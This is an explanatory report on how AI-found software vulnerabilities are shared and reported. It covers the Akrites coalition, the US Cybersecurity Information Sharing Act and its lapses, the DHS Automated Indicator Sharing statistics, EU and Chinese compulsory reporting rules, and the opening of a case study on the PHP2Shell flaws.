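Allbery was replying to Jeremy Stanley, who wanted companies to help differently. Stanley wrote that projects needed more people to do routine maintenance, not an outside consultant telling them what to fix, so that experienced members had time to judge security reports. Akrites' engineers could do some of that maintenance, but the team's stated job is to coordinate and fix flaws.

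Akrites does offer better reports. Perron promised that his team would validate findings before passing them on, remove duplicates and "get a patch ready before any disclosure", with exceptions for some projects. In the same message he said the team would try to involve maintainers early in developing fixes. Jan Schaumann (2026) asked whether this conflicts with having a patch ready before disclosure. It does if "disclosure" includes telling the volunteer maintainers, who would then see the patch only when it was finished. Schaumann added that writing a fix is rarely the hardest part, and that a clear description with a reproducible demonstration usually takes more work. The list's archive contains no reply to him.

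The conflict over secrecy is harder to resolve. The Linux Foundation promised that fixes would return to each project "on maintainers' terms", but the founders called confidentiality "non-negotiable" in their letter, and the pkgconf maintainers refuse to accept it as a condition of receiving a report. Akrites cannot satisfy both demands, and it has not published what it would do with a serious flaw in pkgconf. It could send the report without conditions and risk a leak, or withhold it from the only people who can release a fix under the project's name.

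### Counting the patches people install

In the letter, the founders said they would measure success "in patch deployment, not publication". Attackers learn from published patches, so a patch that nobody installs may put users in more danger. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, supported this measure at the launch.

Suppose 300 products contain the image library, and each runs on the same number of machines. The volunteers release their fix, 240 of the vendors ship it within a month, and half of those vendors' customers install it by then. Anthropic's dashboard would count the flaw as patched on the day the volunteers released the fix, but a month later only 40% of the machines would have it.

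To work out that 40%, Akrites would first need to know which products contain the library. A software bill of materials for each product would show this, but many vendors do not publish one. Akrites would then need to know which vendors had shipped the fix. It uses VEX, a standard format in which a vendor states whether a known flaw affects its product, and these statements could show this if vendors wrote them.

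What customers have installed is the hardest part to find out. Registries count downloads, but one company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times. Internet scans can often identify the version running on a public server, but they cannot reach a viewer on a hospital's internal network. The best records are the hospital's own, and it has little reason to share a list of its unpatched machines. JPMorganChase and the other members could report on their own systems, though large companies with big security teams probably patch faster than most. Akrites has not published its method or any deployment figures.

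The goal also goes beyond the older response team's plans. OpenSSF said that team would help projects that asked for assistance, but expressly ruled out helping businesses deal with their exposure to open-source flaws. The founders have now promised to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers reach them, but have not explained how. Giving the operators patches early would help most, but would also raise the risk of a leak.

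### Since the launch

In the latest public account of Akrites' progress, which dates from 19 August, Robinson told Poireault that the team had a first draft of its tools. They were built on CERT/CC's VINCE, with language models added to merge duplicate reports and write patches. Experts from the member companies were about to test the tools' security, and the team would then run a mix of real and invented reports through them. Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September and planned to release its code for anyone to use.

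No published report confirms that the platform opened, but Akrites has probably been handling cases, since Chainguard's chief executive wrote in September that Athena's more dangerous findings go through it. The Linux Foundation has not published how many engineers Akrites has, how many flaws it has confirmed or disclosed, or how many of its patches maintainers have accepted. Anthropic does publish such totals, without naming the projects. The Linux Foundation also has not reported Akrites taking over any project as maintainer of last resort.

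At Akrites's launch, the Linux Foundation promised to coordinate with government efforts, but neither it nor the White House has said whether Akrites is one of Gold Eagle's unnamed open-source partners. Because the White House also chose VINCE for Gold Eagle, Akrites and Gold Eagle could probably exchange cases with little technical work, but they would first have to agree on who in government may read a report that Akrites restricts to a single case team.

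## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act: why firms share or hold back

Gold Eagle, Athena and Akrites all depend on companies voluntarily sharing what they find. The main US law encouraging this is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which reduces the legal risk of sharing. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The effect of its expiry would depend on how much of companies' reluctance to share comes from legal risk.

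### Ten firms and one finding

Suppose ten firms use the same software and one of them finds a flaw in it. Sharing the finding costs the finder 5 units in staff time, legal advice and the risk of embarrassment. Each of the other nine saves 2 units, because it no longer has to find the flaw itself or recover from an attack. The group gains 9 × 2 − 5 = 13, but the finder loses 5, so a finder that considers only its own gains and losses will not share.

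Now suppose each firm finds a different flaw. If all ten share, each pays 5 and receives 18, so each ends up 13 better off than if nobody had shared. But a firm that withholds its own finding while the others share pays nothing and still receives 18, which economists call free-riding. If all ten withhold, nobody receives anything.

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn of the University of Maryland analysed this problem in 2003. In their model, firms that share security information can reach the same level of security for less money, but each has a reason to break the sharing agreement and rely on the others' spending. They concluded that firms need some added incentive to share if they are to get these benefits. They also found that firms spend less on their own security when they share, so sharing doesn't always make them safer.

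Software flaws differ from this simple example because the finder often needs somebody else to write the fix. A bank that finds the flaw in the invented image library can repair its own copy, but it then has to repeat the repair in every new version. Telling the two volunteers who maintain the library saves that work, so the bank has a selfish reason to tell them, but much less reason to tell other banks.

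### Making it pay to share

A group can refuse to share its findings with firms that contribute nothing. The Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of about 35 security companies, has a rule of this kind. Its head, Michael Daniel, writes in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (2025) that members agree to supply a certain amount of technical intelligence every week. Under such a rule, a firm in the ten-firm example that withholds its finding would save 5 and lose 18. Because a firm gives up 5 to take part and receives 2 from each other member, it gains from joining only if at least three others already share.

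Conditional access has its own drawbacks. A weekly quota rewards quantity, so a member can meet it with findings that help nobody. The hospital in the earlier example has no staff to look for flaws, so it would have no findings to share. The government also cannot use the 2015 Act to run Gold Eagle this way because, under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act does not permit a federal agency to share threat information with a firm only if the firm shares in return, or to tie grants and contracts to sharing.

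Legal protection instead reduces what the finder loses by sharing. Suppose that 3 of its loss of 5 comes from the fear of lawsuits and regulators. A law that removed this fear would cut the loss to 2. The finder would still lose by sharing, but a modest return, such as an early fix worth 4, would now be enough to change its mind, which it would not have been when the loss was 5. Athena offers roughly this combination, since its members get early builds and can rely on the Act.

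Public pressure gives firms a reason to share. If customers have a one-in-five chance of learning that a firm kept quiet about a flaw attackers later used, and the scandal would cost the firm 30, then keeping quiet costs it 6 on average, more than the 5 it costs to share. Public pressure works only if outsiders can find out which firms held back. Anthropic publishes enough figures for critics to object to them. The government has not named Gold Eagle's participants, so outsiders cannot press the companies that stayed out.

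### What the Act protects

Before 2015, company lawyers in almost every sector advised against sharing because of possible lawsuits and antitrust claims, according to Daniel. He concedes that some of the fear may have had little basis. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to break antitrust law. The Act turned such reassurance into statute, and it protects firms that share in four main ways:

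- Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private organisation for sharing or receiving the information the Act covers, under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024).
- Competitors may exchange this information and help each other to prevent or limit attacks without breaking antitrust law. They still may not fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or swap customer lists.
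- Nobody can obtain a report shared with the government through a freedom-of-information request, whether federal or state.
- Regulators may not use a shared report to take action against a firm's lawful activities, although they may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules.

Sharing with the government also does not cost a firm its trade secrets or legal privilege.

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* requires the sharer to have a cybersecurity purpose, protect the information from theft, and remove any details unrelated to the threat that it knows identify someone. If the hospital reported the image flaw and attached a real patient's scan as the file that triggers the crash, it would have to remove the patient's name first. A firm that skips this step loses all of the Act's protections for that report.

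Anyone who receives information under the Act must also respect the lawful limits the sender places on its use. This gives some legal support to the embargoes at Athena and Akrites, beyond whatever their contracts require.

The Act eases much of the worry that reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle would expose a bank to lawsuits or regulators, because it blocks suits over the report and stops regulators from using the report in an enforcement action. It does not stop customers from suing the bank over an attack that used the flaw, and a report showing that the bank knew about the flaw could make such a case more embarrassing.

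The Act also does not require anyone to act on a report. The viewer's vendor could receive a good description of the flaw and do nothing without facing liability under this law. If the hospital belonged to a county government, it would get most of the Act's protections but not those against lawsuits and antitrust claims, which apply only to private organisations and publicly run utilities.

### The report has to go to the right address

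A firm that shares with the government gets protection against lawsuits only if it uses certain channels. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security (DHS) and Justice, lists CISA's automated feed, web forms and email. The protection also applies when a firm writes to its own federal regulator, or discusses with another agency a report it has already shared through one of those channels. A firm that reports directly to the Treasury or the FBI keeps the Act's other protections but loses this one, even if the agency forwards the report to DHS at once.

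The rule dates from a dispute in the Obama administration. Daniel recalls that the FBI wanted companies to be able to share with it directly, but Edward Snowden had recently revealed the extent of US surveillance, and Congress could not have authorised direct sharing with a law enforcement or intelligence agency. Congress instead made DHS the entry point and required it to pass reports on without delay.

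That rule is awkward for Gold Eagle because the Treasury houses the clearinghouse. A report submitted through a CISA web form should qualify, and CISA has hosted its own disclosure platform, VINCE-NT, since September. A report sent to CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon, a private university, would presumably count as sharing between private organisations, which the Act also protects. But the agencies have not said whether Gold Eagle's bulk intake counts as part of the DHS process. In late July the law firm K&L Gates wrote in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* that the administration had issued no guidance on confidentiality for reports to the clearinghouse. In September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, advised companies to start with the Act's protections and, if unsure whether those applied, to check the contract terms for participating.

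The Act does not protect sharing with foreign governments, although it can protect sharing with an ordinary foreign company. An American AI company that reported a flaw to a European government agency would have to rely on other law or on a contract.

### Does an unexploited flaw count?

The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Threat indicators include security vulnerabilities as well as evidence of an attack, such as the internet address of a hacker's server. The term therefore covers flaws that nobody has yet exploited, which make up nearly everything that AI models find.

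The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list that includes "a security vulnerability". A security vulnerability is any feature of a product or procedure that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control", so a flaw can qualify even if nobody has exploited it. DHS and DOJ give a matching example, in which a software publisher shares a vulnerability it has discovered in its own product.

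The image flaw easily fits the definition. An attacker who sends the right picture takes over the program that opens it, bypassing the controls that block unauthorized access to the machine. The flaw qualifies even though an AI model found it, because the definition doesn't depend on the finder. A working exploit should also qualify, because the definition includes methods of exploiting a vulnerability.

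The Act may not cover mistaken reports. The outside firms that checked Anthropic's candidates judged about 6% of them not to be real flaws. A report of a nonexistent flaw arguably doesn't describe a vulnerability, and a vendor whose product was wrongly reported as flawed might be the most likely to sue. The Act's definition does include "anomalous activity that appears to indicate" a vulnerability, which would probably cover a reproducible crash that turned out to be harmless. It would less clearly cover a model's misreading of the code without a crash as evidence. Validating reports before sending them may therefore give the sender some legal protection as well as saving maintainers time.

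The phrase "necessary to describe or identify" also limits what a company can send in bulk. DHS and DOJ warn that the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive may not be covered by the Act, while indicators extracted from the drive would be. By the same logic, an AI company would take less legal risk by sending a description, the affected versions and a test file for each flaw than by sending the full logs of its model's search.

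Some observers nevertheless want Congress to widen the definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. The existing definitions appear to cover flaws in ordinary software, so an update would mostly reassure cautious lawyers. That reassurance has some value because Congress passed the Act to address such caution.

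### Does a patch count?

A patch would have to qualify as a defensive measure, which the Code defines as an "action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" that someone applies to an information system and that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. A patch that makes the image library reject impossible widths seems to fit, because it mitigates a vulnerability once somebody installs it. Wiley Rein's lawyers treat fixes as defensive measures without discussing whether they qualify.

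DHS and DOJ's examples include a firewall rule that blocks malicious traffic and a program that detects a suspicious pattern in web requests, but none changes the vulnerable software itself. The blocking rules that network companies prepare for Athena closely match these examples, while Chainguard's repaired libraries would have to fall under the general wording. The guidance has no legal force. Daniel adds that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which reduced the weight courts give to agencies' readings of statutes, could expose the guidance to challenge.

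The Act offers less help if a patch goes wrong. Its definition of a defensive measure excludes one that substantially harms a system whose owner has not consented to it. That exclusion would rarely apply here, because the hospital's staff would be installing the viewer's update on their own machines. But the section on lawsuits mentions only monitoring systems and sharing or receiving information, not operating a defensive measure, which the Act authorises elsewhere. Wiley Rein's alert describes the protection against lawsuits as covering deployment too, which goes beyond that section's wording. A vendor or clearinghouse that distributed a faulty AI-written patch could argue that any lawsuit was about sharing, while a hospital whose machines had crashed would argue that it was about the damage.

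### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years to force a later debate about privacy and liability. It has since renewed the law for a few months at a time.

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed, during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
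| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

The extension that President Trump signed on 3 February applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Firms that had shared information during the gaps therefore gained protection, though they could not have counted on it at the time. The Act also has a saving clause that keeps its terms in effect for anything shared before it expires, so a flaw that a company reports on 10 December will stay protected even if the law lapses the next day.

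Sharing remained legal during the lapses. The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* (2025) that they could continue but should involve their lawyers and record their reasons. Carrie Cordero and Morgan Peirce of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, wrote in *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (May 2026) that sharing had slowed in the autumn but not collapsed. The security chief of Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among healthcare organisations, saw less willingness to share with the government and less information coming back. Computer Weekly judged the practical effect limited in *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Neither article measures how much sharing fell.

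This makes the White House's warning about Gold Eagle look somewhat overstated. At the launch in July, a senior official told reporters that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", The Record reported. The official was urging Congress to act and so had a reason to put it strongly. Industry associations wrote to House leaders that month that the programme was "fundamentally at risk", according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

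A lapse could still hurt Gold Eagle more than it hurt older arrangements. Health-ISAC's members had been sharing information for years, while companies are still deciding whether to join the clearinghouse. An unfixed flaw is also more sensitive than the address of a hacker's server, which gives lawyers more to worry about. And in 2025, firms probably expected Congress to restore the Act within weeks. Daniel had warned before the first lapse that if Congress deliberately let the law expire, some company lawyers might conclude that sharing that was legal before 2015 was now prohibited.

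Almost everyone involved says they want a longer renewal. Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for 'long-term' reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026) reports that the White House began pressing for one in the spring. Federal News Network describes Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, as a roadblock to otherwise bipartisan efforts, because he wants the bill to address free speech concerns. The Act's name has not helped, since lawyers often shorten it to "CISA 2015" and Daniel has complained that some members of Congress confuse it with the agency called CISA.

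The best chance of a long renewal is the annual defence policy bill. The House version would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). But a July vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed, 50 to 46, because Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the level of funding. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said in mid-November that the bill faced "an uncertain and politically complicated future" after Democrats won both houses.

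Another short extension is more likely. The current one passed as part of a funding law that the Senate approved 90 to 6 in August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026). By 4 December Congress had not passed a replacement. Negotiators were discussing about three more months of funding, into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). The last stopgap extended the Act, so the next one probably would too. If the talks fail, the Act will lapse for a third time, in the same week that the government shuts down.

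### Automated Indicator Sharing

The government has tried to run a national sharing platform before. The 2015 Act required DHS to build a system for receiving threat information from companies in real time, and in 2016 the department started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which is free and voluntary. A participant connects its computer to a government server, which sends out indicators in a standard format that security software can read. A company that submits an indicator stays anonymous to other participants unless it agrees to be named.

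The DHS inspector general has reviewed the system several times. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the yearly totals:

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
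| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The collapse in 2022 happened largely because a federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped taking part. The inspector general, quoted by The Record, attributed the withdrawal to "unspecified security concerns". The recovery in 2024 also came from one source, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and contributed more than four million indicators to each of the system's two main collections. Its contributions made up 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the one for federal agencies.

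Participation fell for more ordinary reasons. The inspector general found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping contributors. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* describes an earlier review, which found that the information was not always good enough to act on in 2019 and 2020, when volume was climbing to its peak. The private participants who spoke to the inspector general for the 2025 report called the system useful, but only 10 of the 135 organisations asked for feedback responded, and none was a federal agency.

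The Act's legal protection stayed in force unchanged from 2016 to 2024, yet the number of participants tripled and then fell by about two thirds. AIS resembles the ten-firm example with no conditions on access, since a company receives the feed whether or not it contributes. According to the Congressional Research Service, most of the indicators have come from government agencies. This suggests that many companies received the feed without contributing, as in the example.

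### From indicators to flaws

Judging by AIS, Gold Eagle will probably depend on a few large contributors. Only a handful of companies can search software at the scale of Anthropic and OpenAI, and either of those two could stop sharing for reasons unrelated to the clearinghouse. A dispute like the government's June order that took Anthropic's strongest models offline could prompt this.

AIS shared more in 2020 than in any other year, but reviewers of that period found the quality lacking. High volume therefore does not show that a platform is useful, and this applies to the hundreds of thousands of cases that CISA expects at Gold Eagle.

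Software flaws differ from AIS indicators in other ways. An attacker can abandon a server within hours, so many indicators soon become useless, but a flaw stays dangerous until people install the patch. One good report about a widely used library may be more useful than a million server addresses. AIS can send an indicator to every participant at once because a defender who learns the address of a malicious server can block it. Sending out an unfixed flaw the same way would help any attacker with access to the feed exploit it. Vulnerability platforms therefore have to choose who sees each report, and companies that must trust that choice have far more at stake than the agency that left AIS over security concerns.

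Unlike contributors to AIS, the finder of a flaw may also get a fix in return. This makes reporting more worthwhile than sharing was in the ten-firm example, provided that reporting through the platform brings the fix sooner than writing to the maintainer directly. Gold Eagle has not yet shown that it does.

Instead of relying on incentives, Congress could also require some organisations to share, such as security firms, cloud providers, hospitals and banks. The Congressional Research Service raises this option and cites a 2022 law that makes certain companies report cyber incidents and ransom payments as a sign that lawmakers have become more willing to require reporting. In the ten-firm example, a penalty of more than 5 for not sharing would be enough to make firms share, if the government could tell which ones had something to report. Others usually notice traces of a ransomware attack,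 but they would have no such evidence that an AI company had found a flaw and not reported it.

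## Compulsory reporting in the European Union and China

The European Union and China both require companies to report software flaws. The EU requires a report once a manufacturer has reliable evidence that attackers have used a flaw in its product, while China requires one once a company learns of the flaw. Most flaws that AI models find therefore fall under China's rule but not the EU's.

### The EU's 24-hour rule

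The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. The duty falls on manufacturers, meaning anyone who sells a product with digital elements in the EU under their own name, and it covers products whose support period has ended, according to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, such as an attacker taking over the channel that delivers a product's security updates. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

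The Act may not cover the hospital's scan viewer, because it exempts medical devices that fall under separate EU rules. Suppose instead that a German company sells a photo-album program containing the hypothetical image library, and attackers use the library's flaw against a customer.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The customer reports a break-in |
| Monday, 16:00 | A first check makes the company reasonably certain that attackers used the flaw, which starts the clock |
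| Tuesday, 16:00 | Deadline for an early warning, which lists the EU countries where the company knows the program is available |
| Thursday, 16:00 | Deadline for a fuller notification, with an initial assessment and any steps users can take |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Deadline for the final report |

The company files once, on the Single Reporting Platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the notification goes to the national response team in the country where the company has its main establishment, here Germany, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The German team then forwards it to its counterparts wherever the program is sold, though in exceptional cases it can delay this on security grounds. If the manufacturer claims such grounds in its 72-hour notification, ENISA cannot see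 the full text until the national team releases it.

The company must also warn affected users, though it may leave out technical details that would help other attackers. Gold Eagle and the private coalitions cannot force a vendor to warn its users.

For now, the reporting rule sets no deadline for fixing a flaw. The final report is due 14 days after a fix exists, so a company that never produces a fix never reaches that deadline. The Act's requirement to address flaws without delay takes effect in December 2027.

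### A flaw that nobody has exploited

If an AI company finds the image flaw before any attacker does, nobody has to report it under the Act. A zero-day with no evidence of malicious use does not trigger the duty, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. The duty also exempts flaws patched before anyone exploits them and flaws exploited only by security testers, according to Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws. The duty would cover only that share, and each report would come after an attack.

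The Act allows anyone to report any flaw voluntarily, but the platform cannot yet accept such reports. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, tells finders who are not manufacturers to contact a national response team directly, and warns that the platform may mark their submissions as invalid. Open-source software stewards, which are organisations that support open-source projects, will have to report exploited flaws from December 2027. The two volunteers who maintain the image library are presumably not stewards.

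### The platform's first months

The platform opened on time, but manufacturers had little chance to prepare. ENISA published the platform's address only the day before, according to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu. That same day, the German industry association Bitkom announced in *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that only three in ten companies were ready.

The first version of ENISA's Single Reporting Platform has no interface for other software, so a person has to type each notification into an English-only web form, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). By mid-October ENISA had added advice for people who had filed a notification by mistake, which suggests that some people had done so. The platform's reminder clock also wrongly set the 72-hour deadline at 48 hours after the early warning,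 so a company that sent its warning two hours after learning of an attack would appear overdue 22 hours too soon. ENISA promised a correction and upgraded the platform to version 1.3 on 4 November, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

Attackers hit refrigeration systems in several EU countries on 1 and 2 November, soon after reporting became compulsory. ENISA, the Commission and Europol's cybercrime centre responded with a joint warning that reminded manufacturers of their new duty to report, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). ENISA has not published how many notifications it has received, about those attacks or in total. Its first report on trends is due by September 2028, 24 months after reporting began.

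### China's 48-hour rule

China's internet regulator, police ministry and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the country's vulnerability reporting rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the main English-language study, companies doing business in China must tell MIIT about flaws in their own products, or in products they use, within 48 hours of discovery. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the 48-hour limit as current law.

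Researchers in China may not publish details of a flaw before there is a patch unless they coordinate with both the product's maker and MIIT. They also may not publish exploit code or exaggerate a flaw's severity. They can still report a flaw to the maker, but they may not pass it to a foreign broker, as the journalist Chang Che explains in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*. They would therefore take a serious legal risk by sending an unpublished flaw to Gold Eagle or Athena.

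Within months, MIIT suspended a partnership with Alibaba because the company had not reported a software flaw to the ministry. An Alibaba researcher had found a very severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, and had first told the American foundation that maintains it, as international practice recommends.

Taken literally, the rules also conflict with the embargoes at Athena and Akrites. A member that sold the photo-album program in China and learned of the image flaw through its coalition would have two days to tell MIIT, while the other members were still keeping it secret. Neither coalition has published how its members handle this conflict. Some foreign firms comply with the rules. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of them on a membership list for MIIT's database of flaws in industrial equipment.

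### From the industry ministry to state security

MIIT does not publish the reports. The rules require it to share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC is not connected to Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC. It runs its own vulnerability database and gives partner organisations access to its reports so they can build protection into their security services.

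Those partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Cary and Del Rosso also identify Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the US insurer Anthem, and a university centre that researches attack and defence. A flaw that a company reports to the industry ministry can thus reach an intelligence service in two steps.

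The intelligence service also runs a separate database, supplied by security companies that join voluntarily and accept quotas. A top-tier member must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that if all 151 members meet their quotas, the database receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

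The evidence that Chinese hackers use flaws reported to the government is mostly indirect. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future concluded from publication dates that the intelligence service's database was probably holding back serious flaws while its hackers used them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the new rules a "likely" cause, though it had less than a year of data. The same year a US congressional commission stated outright in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (USCC, 2022) that the intelligence service exploits flaws submitted to the government. An Atlantic Council researcher concluded from files leaked from the Chinese security firm i-Soon that a Chinese hacking contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the police ministry, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

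Cary and Del Rosso establish who can read the reports, but they do not trace any particular flaw from a company's report under the 2021 rules to an attack. An outsider could hardly do so, since only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can open MIIT's platform. Those readers' access alone is enough to worry a company that has to report an unfixed flaw.

The system may help Chinese defenders too. If security firms can read the reports, they can write rules to detect attacks before a patch exists, much as Athena's network partners do. Cary and Del Rosso think this would be a significant advantage over the US system, but could not confirm that the firms have this access.

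### What compulsion would add

A voluntary platform receives only what its members choose to send, and it encourages free-riding. A legal duty could fix both problems, provided that the government can catch companies that keep quiet. In the earlier example of ten firms, the finder lost 5 units by sharing a finding. If a silent firm has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed 50 units before sharing becomes the better choice for the firm.

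Failures to report are easier to detect under the EU's rule, which is triggered by exploitation, because a break-in usually leaves a victim who may complain or hire investigators. China's rule covers far more flaws, but a firm that finds one in its own code and quietly fixes it leaves little trace. MIIT could punish Alibaba over Log4j because that flaw became widely known.

Compulsory reporting can also help national response teams find a common cause. The Act covers flaws in third-party components, so if attackers exploited the image library in several programs, several vendors would have to report it. The teams could then trace the attacks to the library, though somebody would have to merge the duplicate reports.

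### What compulsion would cost

Under the Chinese rule, MIIT accumulates reports of unfixed flaws. In the spring, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a severe flaw reported by Anthropic. If a company reported such a flaw to MIIT after two days, the ministry would know about it for about 12 days before a fix existed. The EU also collects reports of unfixed flaws, but at least one attacker already knows about each of them, so a leak would do less additional harm.

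Overload is a problem for both the companies that file reports and the agencies that receive them. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. If the EU's duty to report began at discovery, as China's does, those partners alone could have had to file about 1,000 notifications a day by hand. Even the present rule encourages excess reporting. A law firm's article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, advises companies to report "once too often" if they are unsure. Dan Jones points out in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the engineers who write the 24-hour notice are often the ones trying to fix the flaw. He works for Tanium, which sells tools for finding vulnerable machines, but his point holds for any small vendor.

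China's experience also suggests that compulsory reporting can reduce what everyone else learns. CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year, but in 2022 it published ten. One foreign manufacturer told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its products to MIIT but received no reports from the ministry in return, and that reports from researchers in China fell sharply. This is a single anonymous company's account, but it is consistent with the drop in published flaws.

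Cary and Del Rosso advised the United States not to copy any of this. They argued that the government has neither the authority nor the ability to defend private networks, and that makers patched flaws within about nine days in 2018 and 2019, too soon for a central collection to be much use to defenders. The second argument is weaker now because most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects remain unpatched. That delay would give a clearinghouse plenty of time to warn operators, but it would also give a spy with access to the clearinghouse the same time to exploit the flaws.

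Their alternative was to press the organisations that assign CVE identifiers to verify and publish flaws faster, so that all defenders would learn of them together. That would be hard in a year when published records have doubled. The EU's narrow rule looks like the more practical form of compulsion because it asks for a small number of reports about flaws that are already doing damage, though it would not bring many AI findings into a clearinghouse.

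### The US process for keeping a flaw secret

The United States also keeps some flaws for spying. For years the National Security Agency (NSA) bought zero-days and justified keeping them by saying that "nobody but us" could find or use them. Che argues that China's 2021 rules were partly a response to this practice, which Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed.

The US government decides which flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a 2017 White House charter, a board of officials from agencies including the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the CIA weighs the danger to the public against the value for intelligence, and the NSA acts as its secretariat. The process generally favours disclosure, according to Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline*. AI should strengthen that preference, because the "nobody but us" argument for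 keeping a flaw secret fails if another model can find the same flaw next month.

The charter excludes flaws that come from outside researchers and that the government intends to disclose quickly. This fits CISA's promise that reports to its disclosure programme will not go through the process. The same promise should therefore cover a company that sends a flaw to Gold Eagle through CISA's platform, but the administration does not appear to have confirmed this for the clearinghouse. It is less certain that the promise covers reports that arrive in bulk by another route.

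Any flaws that Gold Eagle finds itself, for example with Anthropic's Mythos, are a different case. The equities process was written for flaws found by government-run searches, so the board could in principle decide to keep them secret. The Treasury must consult the NSA on the clearinghouse, and the NSA is also the agency with the most use for such flaws.

Even for submitted flaws, the exemption only means that no board will consider keeping them. It does not forbid an agency that can read a report from using the flaw until the patch comes out. Gold Eagle is voluntary, so a company that worries about this can stay out. If Congress required companies to report flaws as soon as they found them, the law would also need to ban agencies from using those flaws before they were patched. Otherwise, American companies would have the same reason for distrust that foreign companies have in China.

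## PHP2Shell: a test in October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, an open-source programming language, released emergency patches for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. PHP runs on an estimated 69.3% of websites, according to IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era*. Researchers had used AI to find the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, and a leak ended about two months of secret preparation. Gold Eagle, Athena and Akrites had all launched by then.

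### A problem first noticed in 2024

When a script exceeds PHP's memory limit, PHP abandons the request, cleans up and moves on to the next one. If this happens while PHP is still preparing the request, it cleans up half-built data as if it were complete, which corrupts its memory. An attacker can trigger this by uploading a file of a carefully chosen size, according to *php2shell* by the web host OVHcloud. A second flaw is that the clean-up is incomplete, so data left over from one visitor's request can affect the next visitor's.

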